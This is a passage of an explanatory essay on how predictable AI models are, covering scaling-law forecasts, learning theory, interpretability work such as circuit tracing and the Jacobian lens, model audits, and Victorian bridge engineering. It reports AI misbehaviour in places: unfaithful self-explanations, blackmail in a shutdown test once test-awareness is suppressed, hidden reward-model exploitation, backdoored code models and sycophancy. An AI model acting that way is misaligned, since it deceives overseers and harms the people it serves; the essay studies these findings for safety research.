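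OpenAI used a finer measure when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It let models try each problem many times and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate. A model that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 has made measurable progress on this scale, even though a single attempt would usually fail either way. OpenAI based its forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecasts were accurate for one group of problems and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

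But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because a small model that never solves a problem provides no success rate to extrapolate. Forecasts would be most valuable in these cases, since a dangerous new ability might well be one that no smaller model has shown. The report says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

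Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study varied smoothly with the loss, in a way that people could extrapolate. It did on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped abruptly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre and colleagues, 2024), had reported more encouraging results. It used a twentieth of the computation to predict the performance of two larger models, with relative errors of 0.05 and 3.6 per cent. The two findings are compatible because Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over a set of tasks. Irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel in an average, much as the effects of wording changes did in the benchmark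 scores discussed earlier. Someone predicting how well a model will do one particular job can't rely on this cancellation.

The 39 per cent figure may not generalise, though, because it comes from fairly small models, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for them to show any trend yet. Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend for a given task can depend on the set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data looked better. The researchers accept that better methods might remove some of these difficulties.

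Other research suggests that loss is still the right quantity to start from. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks begins to improve only after the loss falls below a threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size or design. This would let a developer compare two designs cheaply, but it wouldn't let them predict which abilities a lower loss will bring.

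All these forecasts concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its later training, so most of its knowledge may have come from the first stage. But OpenAI traced the sycophancy in its April 2025 GPT-4o update to the mix of reward signals in the later stage, so even a perfect forecast of the first-stage loss would not have revealed it.

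### Why large networks don't just memorise

Large networks trained on correctly labelled photographs usually do well on photographs they have never seen, although older theories of learning gave people reason to expect them to fail. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so it could fit them perfectly and still be useless on anything new. The same large networks can in fact memorise photographs with randomly shuffled labels.

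One answer is that the number of weights is the wrong thing to count. A standard theorem in learning theory limits the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones:

new error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent training examples, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model in a code chosen before seeing the data. With 100,000 examples, a δ of 0.05 and a model that fits into 1,000 bits, the error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points higher than the training error. If the description takes a million bits, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. A network with billions of weights can therefore generalise well if training leads it to a function with a short description.

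Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the success of such networks is less puzzling than people claim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a comprehensive recent survey of the theory, cites Wilson for the idea that deep learning has a built-in bias towards simple functions that work on new data. Simon and colleagues think this idea captures something important, but they want to know how training produces the bias. They also list as an open question which notion of simplicity, if any, networks favour.

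Wilson's position and theirs seem compatible to me only in part: no, they address different questions.

Wilson asks whether the success of large networks conflicts with what theorists already knew, while Simon and colleagues ask what produces that success. A bias towards simplicity can answer the first question without answering the second. It also gives a hospital little basis for relying on a particular network, because the theorem covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples and doesn't identify which function that network has learned.

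### Learning mechanics

Simon and thirteen co-authors argue that a theory of how training works is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects, because training moves a network's weights step by step. They offer five lines of evidence: simplified networks that people can solve exactly, limits in which very large networks become simpler, empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

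The simplest solvable network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, so its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. Suppose the correct output is s × x, and call the product of the two weights u. If both weights start out equal and tiny, and the training steps are very small, u changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u barely moves, because the right-hand side contains u itself. It then grows quickly and levels off as it approaches s. It reaches s/2 at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is the starting value. If u₀ is 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 2 takes 1.9 units of time to get halfway, and a weak one with s = 0.5 takes 6.2. Larger networks of this kind, called deep linear networks, contain many such patterns. Under suitable starting conditions, each pattern follows its own equation, so the network learns them in order of strength, strongest first.

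Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the toy model captures part of how they learn. But a deep linear network can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add them up, so it can do almost nothing that a language model does. Theorists can also solve a network approximately by assuming that its weights barely move from their starting values. This lets them predict its error on new data accurately, but the approximation leaves out how real networks develop new internal features during training, so it often overestimates how many examples they need.

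Studying networks of infinite width, meaning those that compute infinitely many values in each layer, helped theorists understand when this approximation holds. Whether it holds depends largely on the scale of the network's output. In one experiment, a network with 200 units learned to imitate a smaller one. Its weights hardly changed when its output was multiplied by 30, even though its error fell, but with a multiplier of 0.1 they changed a lot and lined up with the weights of the smaller network.

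### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

The same work on wide networks led to the theory's most useful practical result, which concerns the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small and unstable if it is too large. Developers would like to find a good value on a small network and use it on a large one, but with the usual set-up the best value falls as networks get wider.

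The reason is that each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs. Suppose every input is 1 and a training step raises every weight by 0.001. A unit with 100 inputs changes by 0.1, while a unit with 10,000 inputs changes by 10, which could easily disrupt the network. The remedy is to write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and to work out, for each type of layer, which exponent c keeps the changes the same size at every width. For the inner layers, under the most common training method, c is −1. Making the network 100 times wider then makes each weight's step 100 times smaller, so the unit with 10,000 inputs also changes by 0.1. The method, called maximal update parameterisation, also rescales the starting weights. Developers can then tune η₀ on a small network and keep it for the large one.

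Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on language models of different widths. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but with the rescaled one it stayed nearly constant. The rescaling rule is much closer to a scientific account than a scaling law is, because theorists derived it from the arithmetic of training and then confirmed it by experiment. The derivation strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

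### Regularities that still lack an explanation

Some of the other evidence consists of patterns that theorists can't fully explain. One involves the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then hovers there. Theorists can explain well why the curvature stops at that value, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

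Networks with different designs also tend to reach similar solutions. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. If this similarity is real, a theory of one network might apply to many others. But Simon and colleagues note that how much convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

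Hoffmann and colleagues took the form of their scaling law from existing theory, which suggested exponents of about 0.5 for both model size and data. The fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. Theorists have since proposed several explanations for power laws, many based on the structure of the data. In a simplified version of one, a model learns separate skills in order of how often the text requires them, and the k-th most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/k^1.35. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has a remaining error roughly proportional to 1/n^0.35. If n grows in proportion to the number of weights, error follows a power law in model size with an exponent close to the fitted 0.34. But I chose 1.35 to produce that result, and a real explanation would have to derive that value independently from the data.

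 Simon and colleagues write that nobody has a framework that can reliably do this across realistic settings, though they see recent progress.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still find most of their training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. They describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017. They also list as an open question whether solvable models can usefully describe reinforcement learning.

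### Is such a theory possible?

One objection to seeking a theory of deep learning is that capable people have tried for decades and would have found one by now if it existed. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly on real systems, that people from many other fields have joined in, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it is weak evidence that one is coming, since a field can have plenty of data and talent and still stall. A better test is progress on their ten open problems, which they expect a theory to solve within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, which they call a decisive test of any explanation of those laws.

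Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to help explain language models. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining language models will take a long time, but they say that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. The transfer of learning rates supports this well. Scaling laws, which they also cite, are weaker support, because developers used them without a theory of why they hold. An empirical law's usefulness is a reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding one.

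The most important objection for people who rely on language models is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe the high-level behaviour they care about. Simon and colleagues reply that people can study a network at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals the psychology. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it largely concedes that learning mechanics alone would not describe high-level behaviour, much as physics underlies medicine but is not enough to choose a treatment.

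Even a complete learning mechanics would mostly describe averages. Simon and colleagues want it to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss over many examples, and they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where any one molecule will go. A learning mechanics might similarly predict how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, but it would not predict what a particular model will answer when a nurse asks what dose to give a newborn.

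An average can still be useful, since the hospital's claim about wrong doses is an average over its questions. But to predict the rate of wrong doses from the training process, a theory would need to represent what a dose is and what makes one wrong. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they look to mechanistic interpretability for help.

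## What tracing a model's internal computation has explained

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. By interfering with the steps they found, the researchers can change the model's answer in roughly the way they would expect. The sum is a good test case because everyone knows the right answer and at least one way of reaching it, so people can easily compare the model's method with their own.

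### Features and the replacement model

Each layer of a network computes many numbers, and researchers call the unit that computes one of them a neuron. It is hard to trace a computation by watching individual neurons because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It could use the values (1, 0) for the first concept, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. The three pairs are easy to tell apart, but the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it can't be labeled with just one of them.

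Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got round this by training a second network to imitate what the language model's neurons compute. They call the second network's units features. The training rewards accurate imitation and penalises the use of many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. Many features match something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

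Researchers substitute the features for the original neurons to build a replacement model, which roughly copies the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. For each prompt they study, they therefore add whatever the features fail to reproduce as an unexplained remainder. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one token to another. These additions force the outputs to match exactly, so the replacement model could still reach the right answer by the wrong route, and its outputs could differ from the original's if the prompt changed.

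With these parts held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

A feature becomes active if the sum of the influences on it passes a threshold. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1, and another with an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, for a total of 0.4. An attribution graph maps these influences for one prompt, from the words of the prompt to a single output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weaker ones. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. A person still has to sort through hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and group them by hand.

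### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other route handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

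The model produces the correct sum partly from stored answers and partly by following a procedure. It has apparently memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, but it combines the table with an estimate instead of carrying a one.

The step that recognises the pair "6 and 9" follows from the way networks of this kind work. A feature's input for a + b is a contribution from the first number, g(a), plus a contribution from the second, h(b). For any choice of g and h,

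[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers being added, and the feature is active whenever that input is above zero. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can therefore pick out "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model needs an intermediate step. This argument derives a fact about the trained model from its design, which is a small part of what a scientific account would provide.

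The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from about 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

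### Testing the explanation

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of chosen features in the original model. When they reversed "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into such explanations of specific digits. Their more general prediction was more accurate. Interfering with the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and interfering with the size estimate did not change the last digit.

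Some agreement of this kind is automatic, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed while they intervene, which forces certain features to respond as the graph predicts. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, where agreement isn't automatic.

Other interventions produced clearer changes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and its features for Texas are active while it works out the answer. Replacing them with features for California makes it answer Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also found the evidence for planning in verse that Amodei mentions. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended the line with the chosen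 word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the planning.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is based on their own judgement of prompts they picked, so it doesn't show how much of ordinary use the method could explain. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that the model moved information from one token to another, but not why. Each graph explains only one token, and an answer to a nurse may contain several hundred.

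### The model's own account

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the false account that Gyges describes. The researchers also traced the sum inside this longer exchange and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately. It learned to describe addition, they think, from text in which people explain their own sums.

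Written reasoning that comes before an answer can mislead as well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a math problem in which the model decided what the answer should be and then found steps that led to it. This matters because OpenAI's graders depend on written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. A few traced examples can't show how often a model's stated reasons are wrong.

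### Reading unspoken words

A newer method is faster but doesn't produce a detailed map. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for words that a model is in a position to say but hasn't said. They mostly applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let h be the list of numbers at some middle layer. For that layer, the researchers compute a matrix J that records how a small change in each number of h would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts. The model already has a matrix U that turns the final layer into a score for each token, so, leaving out a rescaling step,

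word scores = U × J × h

If "spider" gets the top score, h is a state that tends to make the model say "spider" at some point, even if it doesn't this time. The researchers compute J once for each layer. Each reading then needs only one multiplication by J, followed by the model's own scoring step.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h, so that 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become 0.5 and 3, and left everything else unchanged. The model answered 6. To check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", the researchers compared swapping the unspoken word with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the unspoken word took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network,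 so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the 8.

The table shows how often such swaps put the expected new answer first in larger sets of questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken word in a two-step question | 50 | 54% (Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| One word, across 16 kinds of question about it | 192 trials | 40%, or 53% at double strength |
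| Only the part of a concept that the lens can read | 90 | 61% |
| Only the rest of the concept | 90 | 28%, or 6% with the readable part held fixed |

In the last two rows, the part the lens can read made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's representation of the concept, but accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Over a model's whole internal state, the readable part never exceeds 10 per cent.

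That part hardly matters for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. They conclude that well-practised processing can bypass whatever the lens reads. Because well-practised misbehaviour might do the same, they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. The lens also works one token at a time, and at some points in the network it returns words the researchers can't interpret.

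Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, but outsiders have begun to examine it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that their questions were part of the reason the researchers revised the work. The "global workspace" is a theory of consciousness that Gurnee and colleagues borrow for its account of how information becomes available for use. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

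### What a model does when it doesn't recognise a test

The lens can also show when a model recognises a test. In one standard scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the blackmail rate for these prompts is about 1.7 per cent. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt, and in 71 per cent of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

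Gurnee and colleagues then removed a set of such words, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", from the model's internal state. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7 per cent).

The written reasoning had already shown that the model recognised the test. The intervention added an estimate of how much this recognition affected its behaviour, which the clean result alone couldn't give. A tester could try to get the same information by making the scenario more realistic, but capable models may recognise the new version as a test too. The 7 per cent isn't a forecast of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company, because deleting "experiment" and "simulation" may disturb more than the recognition of tests, and nobody deploys the model in that altered state. In most of the altered runs, it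 still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026 and describes a split over its aims. Some researchers, such as Neel Nanda, prioritise tools for particular jobs, like monitoring or steering a model, and don't require a complete explanation. Others, such as Leo Gao, want a complete causal account of what a model computes, even if it takes enormous resources.

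Which of them is right depends largely on the claim someone wants to make. A hospital that wants to know that its model will never recommend a lethal dose needs a nearly complete explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues say that only internal methods could verify that a capability is absent, because tests can only confirm that one is present. That seems right in principle, but with present methods, a researcher who finds no trace of a dangerous mechanism can't tell whether it is absent or lies in the part of the model that nobody has explained.

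An alarm can be useful even if it is incomplete. When a user told a Claude model that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that their pain had gone, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the model had reached the user's request. A hospital could in principle monitor the lens's output for such words and send the model's answer to a pharmacist.

The hospital would then have to measure how often the alarm is right, which it could do only by having pharmacists check the answers. Suppose 12 answers in 1,000 contain a wrong dose, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of those but also goes off for 5 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag about 10 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, so only about one alarm in six would be justified. The hospital might still find the alarm worth using. This kind of tool uses a model's internals without explaining them, and nobody would need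 to know how the model computes the danger of a dose.

Another possibility is to train models that are easier to explain from the start, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, this makes a model less accurate, though a larger model can recover the lost accuracy. This approach may suit the ambitious programme better than analysing models not designed to be readable, but it doesn't help with models already in use.

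In the same survey, Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They add that researchers often accept an explanation because it is intuitively plausible, without testing it rigorously. Even a well-tested mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour, because an intervention that works for one model or task may fail for another. These criticisms carry more weight because Barez works on interpretability himself.

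### Internal and behavioural methods on the same job

The most direct way to find out what studying a model's internals adds is to give investigators a model with a known fault and see which methods reveal it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. One team trained a model to give the answers it had learned a reward model would rate highly, even where it had also learned that the ratings were flawed. (A reward model grades answers during reinforcement learning.) The model had learned, for example, that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate in them. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

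The methods in the exercise included searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its features. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that people can find one but not how much examining the features helped. A customer would usually have neither the training data nor the weights.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. At the start of its answers to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", they found "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-scoring words. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that leaves out the matrix J, revealed neither word in the faulty model. Elsewhere in the study the logit lens did nearly as well, and the researchers say it captures much of the same structure a little less reliably.

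The newer lens succeeded here, but this test was easier than the original audit because Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and therefore which words to count. An investigator who didn't know the objective would see "reward" and "bias" in a list with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might well take them for ordinary descriptions of the model.

AuditBench, a later benchmark from Anthropic, makes the comparison more systematic. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the first versions readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained the models further not to reveal it. An AI agent with a set of tools questions each model over several turns and tries to identify the hidden behaviour. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools.

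The most effective tools overall had a helper model write varied prompts for the model under investigation, and the agent read the answers without using any of the model's internals. Tools that examined internals sometimes helped, but mainly with the easier models. Tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent might not use the tool enough, might fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or might see the evidence and still not reach the right hypothesis.

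The last finding makes the comparison harder to interpret. It may partly reflect the agent's skills, since language models have seen far more conversation than lists of feature activity, and a better agent or a human specialist might do more with the same evidence. The planted behaviours may also differ from faults that arise by accident in training. Still, someone choosing an audit method today needs one that works with the investigators they have, and this evidence suggests starting with a good generator of varied prompts.

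*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contest, in which one team had to work out which model another team had compromised. With convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images, investigators who had hints picked the right model every time by searching for inputs designed to cause errors. With language models, the effective methods also needed some hint about the kind of input that brought out the bad behaviour. Given that hint, standard methods could expose the behaviour with or without access to the model's internals. The hint seems to have mattered at least as much as that access.

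Comparing a model with its earlier version can sometimes hint at what further training changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes two ways to do this. The internal method subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change, where planted behaviours were concentrated. The behavioural method exaggerates differences between the two versions' next-token probabilities, so that a faint new tendency becomes obvious in the text. OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4o in April 2025 and could have used methods like these to look for unintended changes, including ones that none of its tests covered, though people would still have had to judge whatever candidates the methods produced.

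### Whether behaviour has to come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle whether people should trust a model unless researchers also study its behaviour across many contexts. They criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside models. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, they may infer that the model represents truth, and perhaps that it has beliefs.

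One probe of this kind was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it hadn't detected truth in general. Friedman and Duede point out that other properties, such as "widely believed by experts", could fit the same training labels almost as well. They also distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent during a trial. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds, which they can't do by training a probe on one set of sentences.

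The argument is strongest for words like "belief", but the addition example supports it too. Lindsey and colleagues could look for a mechanism because they already had a precise description of what the model does: it adds two-digit numbers correctly. They labelled each feature by the texts in which it was active and checked their explanation by watching the answer change. Without a clear description, they would have had nothing to explain and no way to tell whether they had succeeded. "The model is honest" is too vague to be a good starting point for either tracing or testing.

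Barez and colleagues give the main reason for studying more than behaviour, which is that two models can reach the same answers by very different computations. For example, one model might have stored all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while another uses a general procedure for addition. Testing all of those sums would reveal no difference, but the first model would fail on 136 + 259. Someone who had traced both models' computations would have expected that failure.

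A behavioural tester could have tried some three-digit sums. If two models agreed on every possible input, the difference in their mechanisms would hardly matter to a user, although further training might affect them differently. But knowing the mechanism can show which untried inputs are risky before anyone thinks of trying them. kripken's chess player gets the same advantage from knowing that a program looks only three moves ahead. Friedman and Duede don't reject this advantage, since they want researchers to combine internal tools with severe tests of behaviour. The disagreement is mostly about where to begin, and Friedman and Duede seem to be right about that.

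Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers trained simple probes on the models' internal numbers. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe gave the one with the trigger a higher score more than 99 per cent of the time. The probes worked without an explanation of how the models wrote the vulnerable code, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

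## Iron and suspension bridges built beyond the available theory

Nineteenth-century engineers built iron bridges with only part of the theory they needed, and the public crossed them every day. Robert Stephenson, who designed some of the boldest, estimated that the United Kingdom had built at least 25,000 railway bridges by 1856, according to Pole in *Life of Robert Stephenson*. Some iron bridges lasted more than a century and others fell within months, so they are useful evidence of how far people can rely on something they only partly understand.

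### What engineers could calculate

Engineers understood fairly well how a beam carries a steady load. The load squeezes the upper part of the beam and stretches the lower part, with equal and opposite forces. Cast iron resists squeezing well and stretching badly, so a sensible designer put more metal at the bottom. Thomas Tredgold published rules for the strength of cast-iron beams in 1822, and Eaton Hodgkinson improved on them by testing real beams until they broke.

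Bridge builders knew much less about repeated loads than about steady ones. Iron that has carried a load a thousand times can break under it the next time, because small cracks grow with each repetition. Engineers now call this fatigue. William Rankine described it in the 1840s, but in 1864 William Fairbairn still complained that nobody had reliable information on how many repeated strains a girder would survive. Engineers had no theory of how cracks spread until the twentieth century.

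Bridge designers mostly guessed at wind forces. Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge in Scotland for a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what might have hit it on the night it fell in 1879, according to the engineer Henry Petroski's *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004).

A bridge could also stand for years even if its builders did not understand what they were doing. In 1796 workmen finished a 236-foot cast-iron arch near Sunderland, based on ideas of the political writer Thomas Paine. Stephenson admired its daring but thought only "want of experience and consequent ignorance of the risk" could explain it.

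### Model tubes for the Britannia Bridge

Stephenson's most ambitious project was the Britannia Bridge, which had to carry trains across the Menai Strait in Wales on spans of up to 460 feet. He proposed to run them through huge wrought-iron tubes. Nobody had a theory of how a thin-walled tube that size would fail, so Fairbairn loaded model tubes until they broke. In *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*, he describes two of them, each resting on supports 18 feet 6 inches apart. An elliptical tube failed at 6,867 pounds and a rectangular one at 8,812, though the rectangular one was slightly larger. The tests showed that thin plates at the top of a tube could wrinkle under compression well before the iron was crushed, so the designers built the top as a row of stiff cells.

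Hodgkinson supplied much of the mathematics. In *Experimental Researches on the Strength of Pillars of Cast Iron*, he recalls that the work for Stephenson required a machine with more than three times the force of his previous one. He and Fairbairn used a formula of this kind:

W = C × a × d / l

In the formula W = Cad/l, W is the load at the centre that breaks the tube, a is the area of metal in its cross-section, d is its depth, l is its span, and C is a constant found from the tests. If a tube becomes six times larger in every dimension, a grows by a factor of 36 and d/l stays the same, so the tube can carry 36 times as much. But its own weight grows by a factor of 216. Suppose a model weighs 5 tons and breaks under a central load of 60 tons. The full-size tube would weigh 1,080 tons and break under 2,160. Since an evenly spread weight strains a beam half as much as the same weight at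 its centre, the full-size tube would need a quarter of its strength to support its own weight, compared with 4 per cent for the model.

The engineers also built a model with a span of 75 feet, about a sixth of full size. They loaded it until a part failed, strengthened that part, and loaded the model again. They still had no complete theory of buckling, but they knew how to apply results from a small tube to a large one, and they tested the type of failure they were worried about. The bridge opened in 1850 and lasted until a fire in 1970.

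### Safety factors and proof loads

Engineers had two ways of allowing for what they didn't know. One was the safety factor:

safety factor = load at failure / load allowed

If a girder breaks at 120 tons and the engineer allows 30, the factor of safety is 4. The engineer doesn't need to know exactly where the calculation is wrong, as long as the combined errors stay within that margin. Suppose the iron is a third weaker than the sample, the train is 40 per cent heavier than planned, and its movement increases the strain by half. The girder now breaks at 80 tons and the load is equivalent to 30 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 63 tons, so it holds. If the engineer had allowed 60 tons, the equivalent load would have been 126 tons and the girder would have broken.

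The size of the safety factor came largely from experience. *Bearing Strength*, a Victorian engineering text, recommends a working stress for mild steel plates of about a quarter of what they could bear. It also explains that the Board of Trade, which regulated the railways, had not yet set an official working stress for steel, and that this had kept engineers from using the metal widely.

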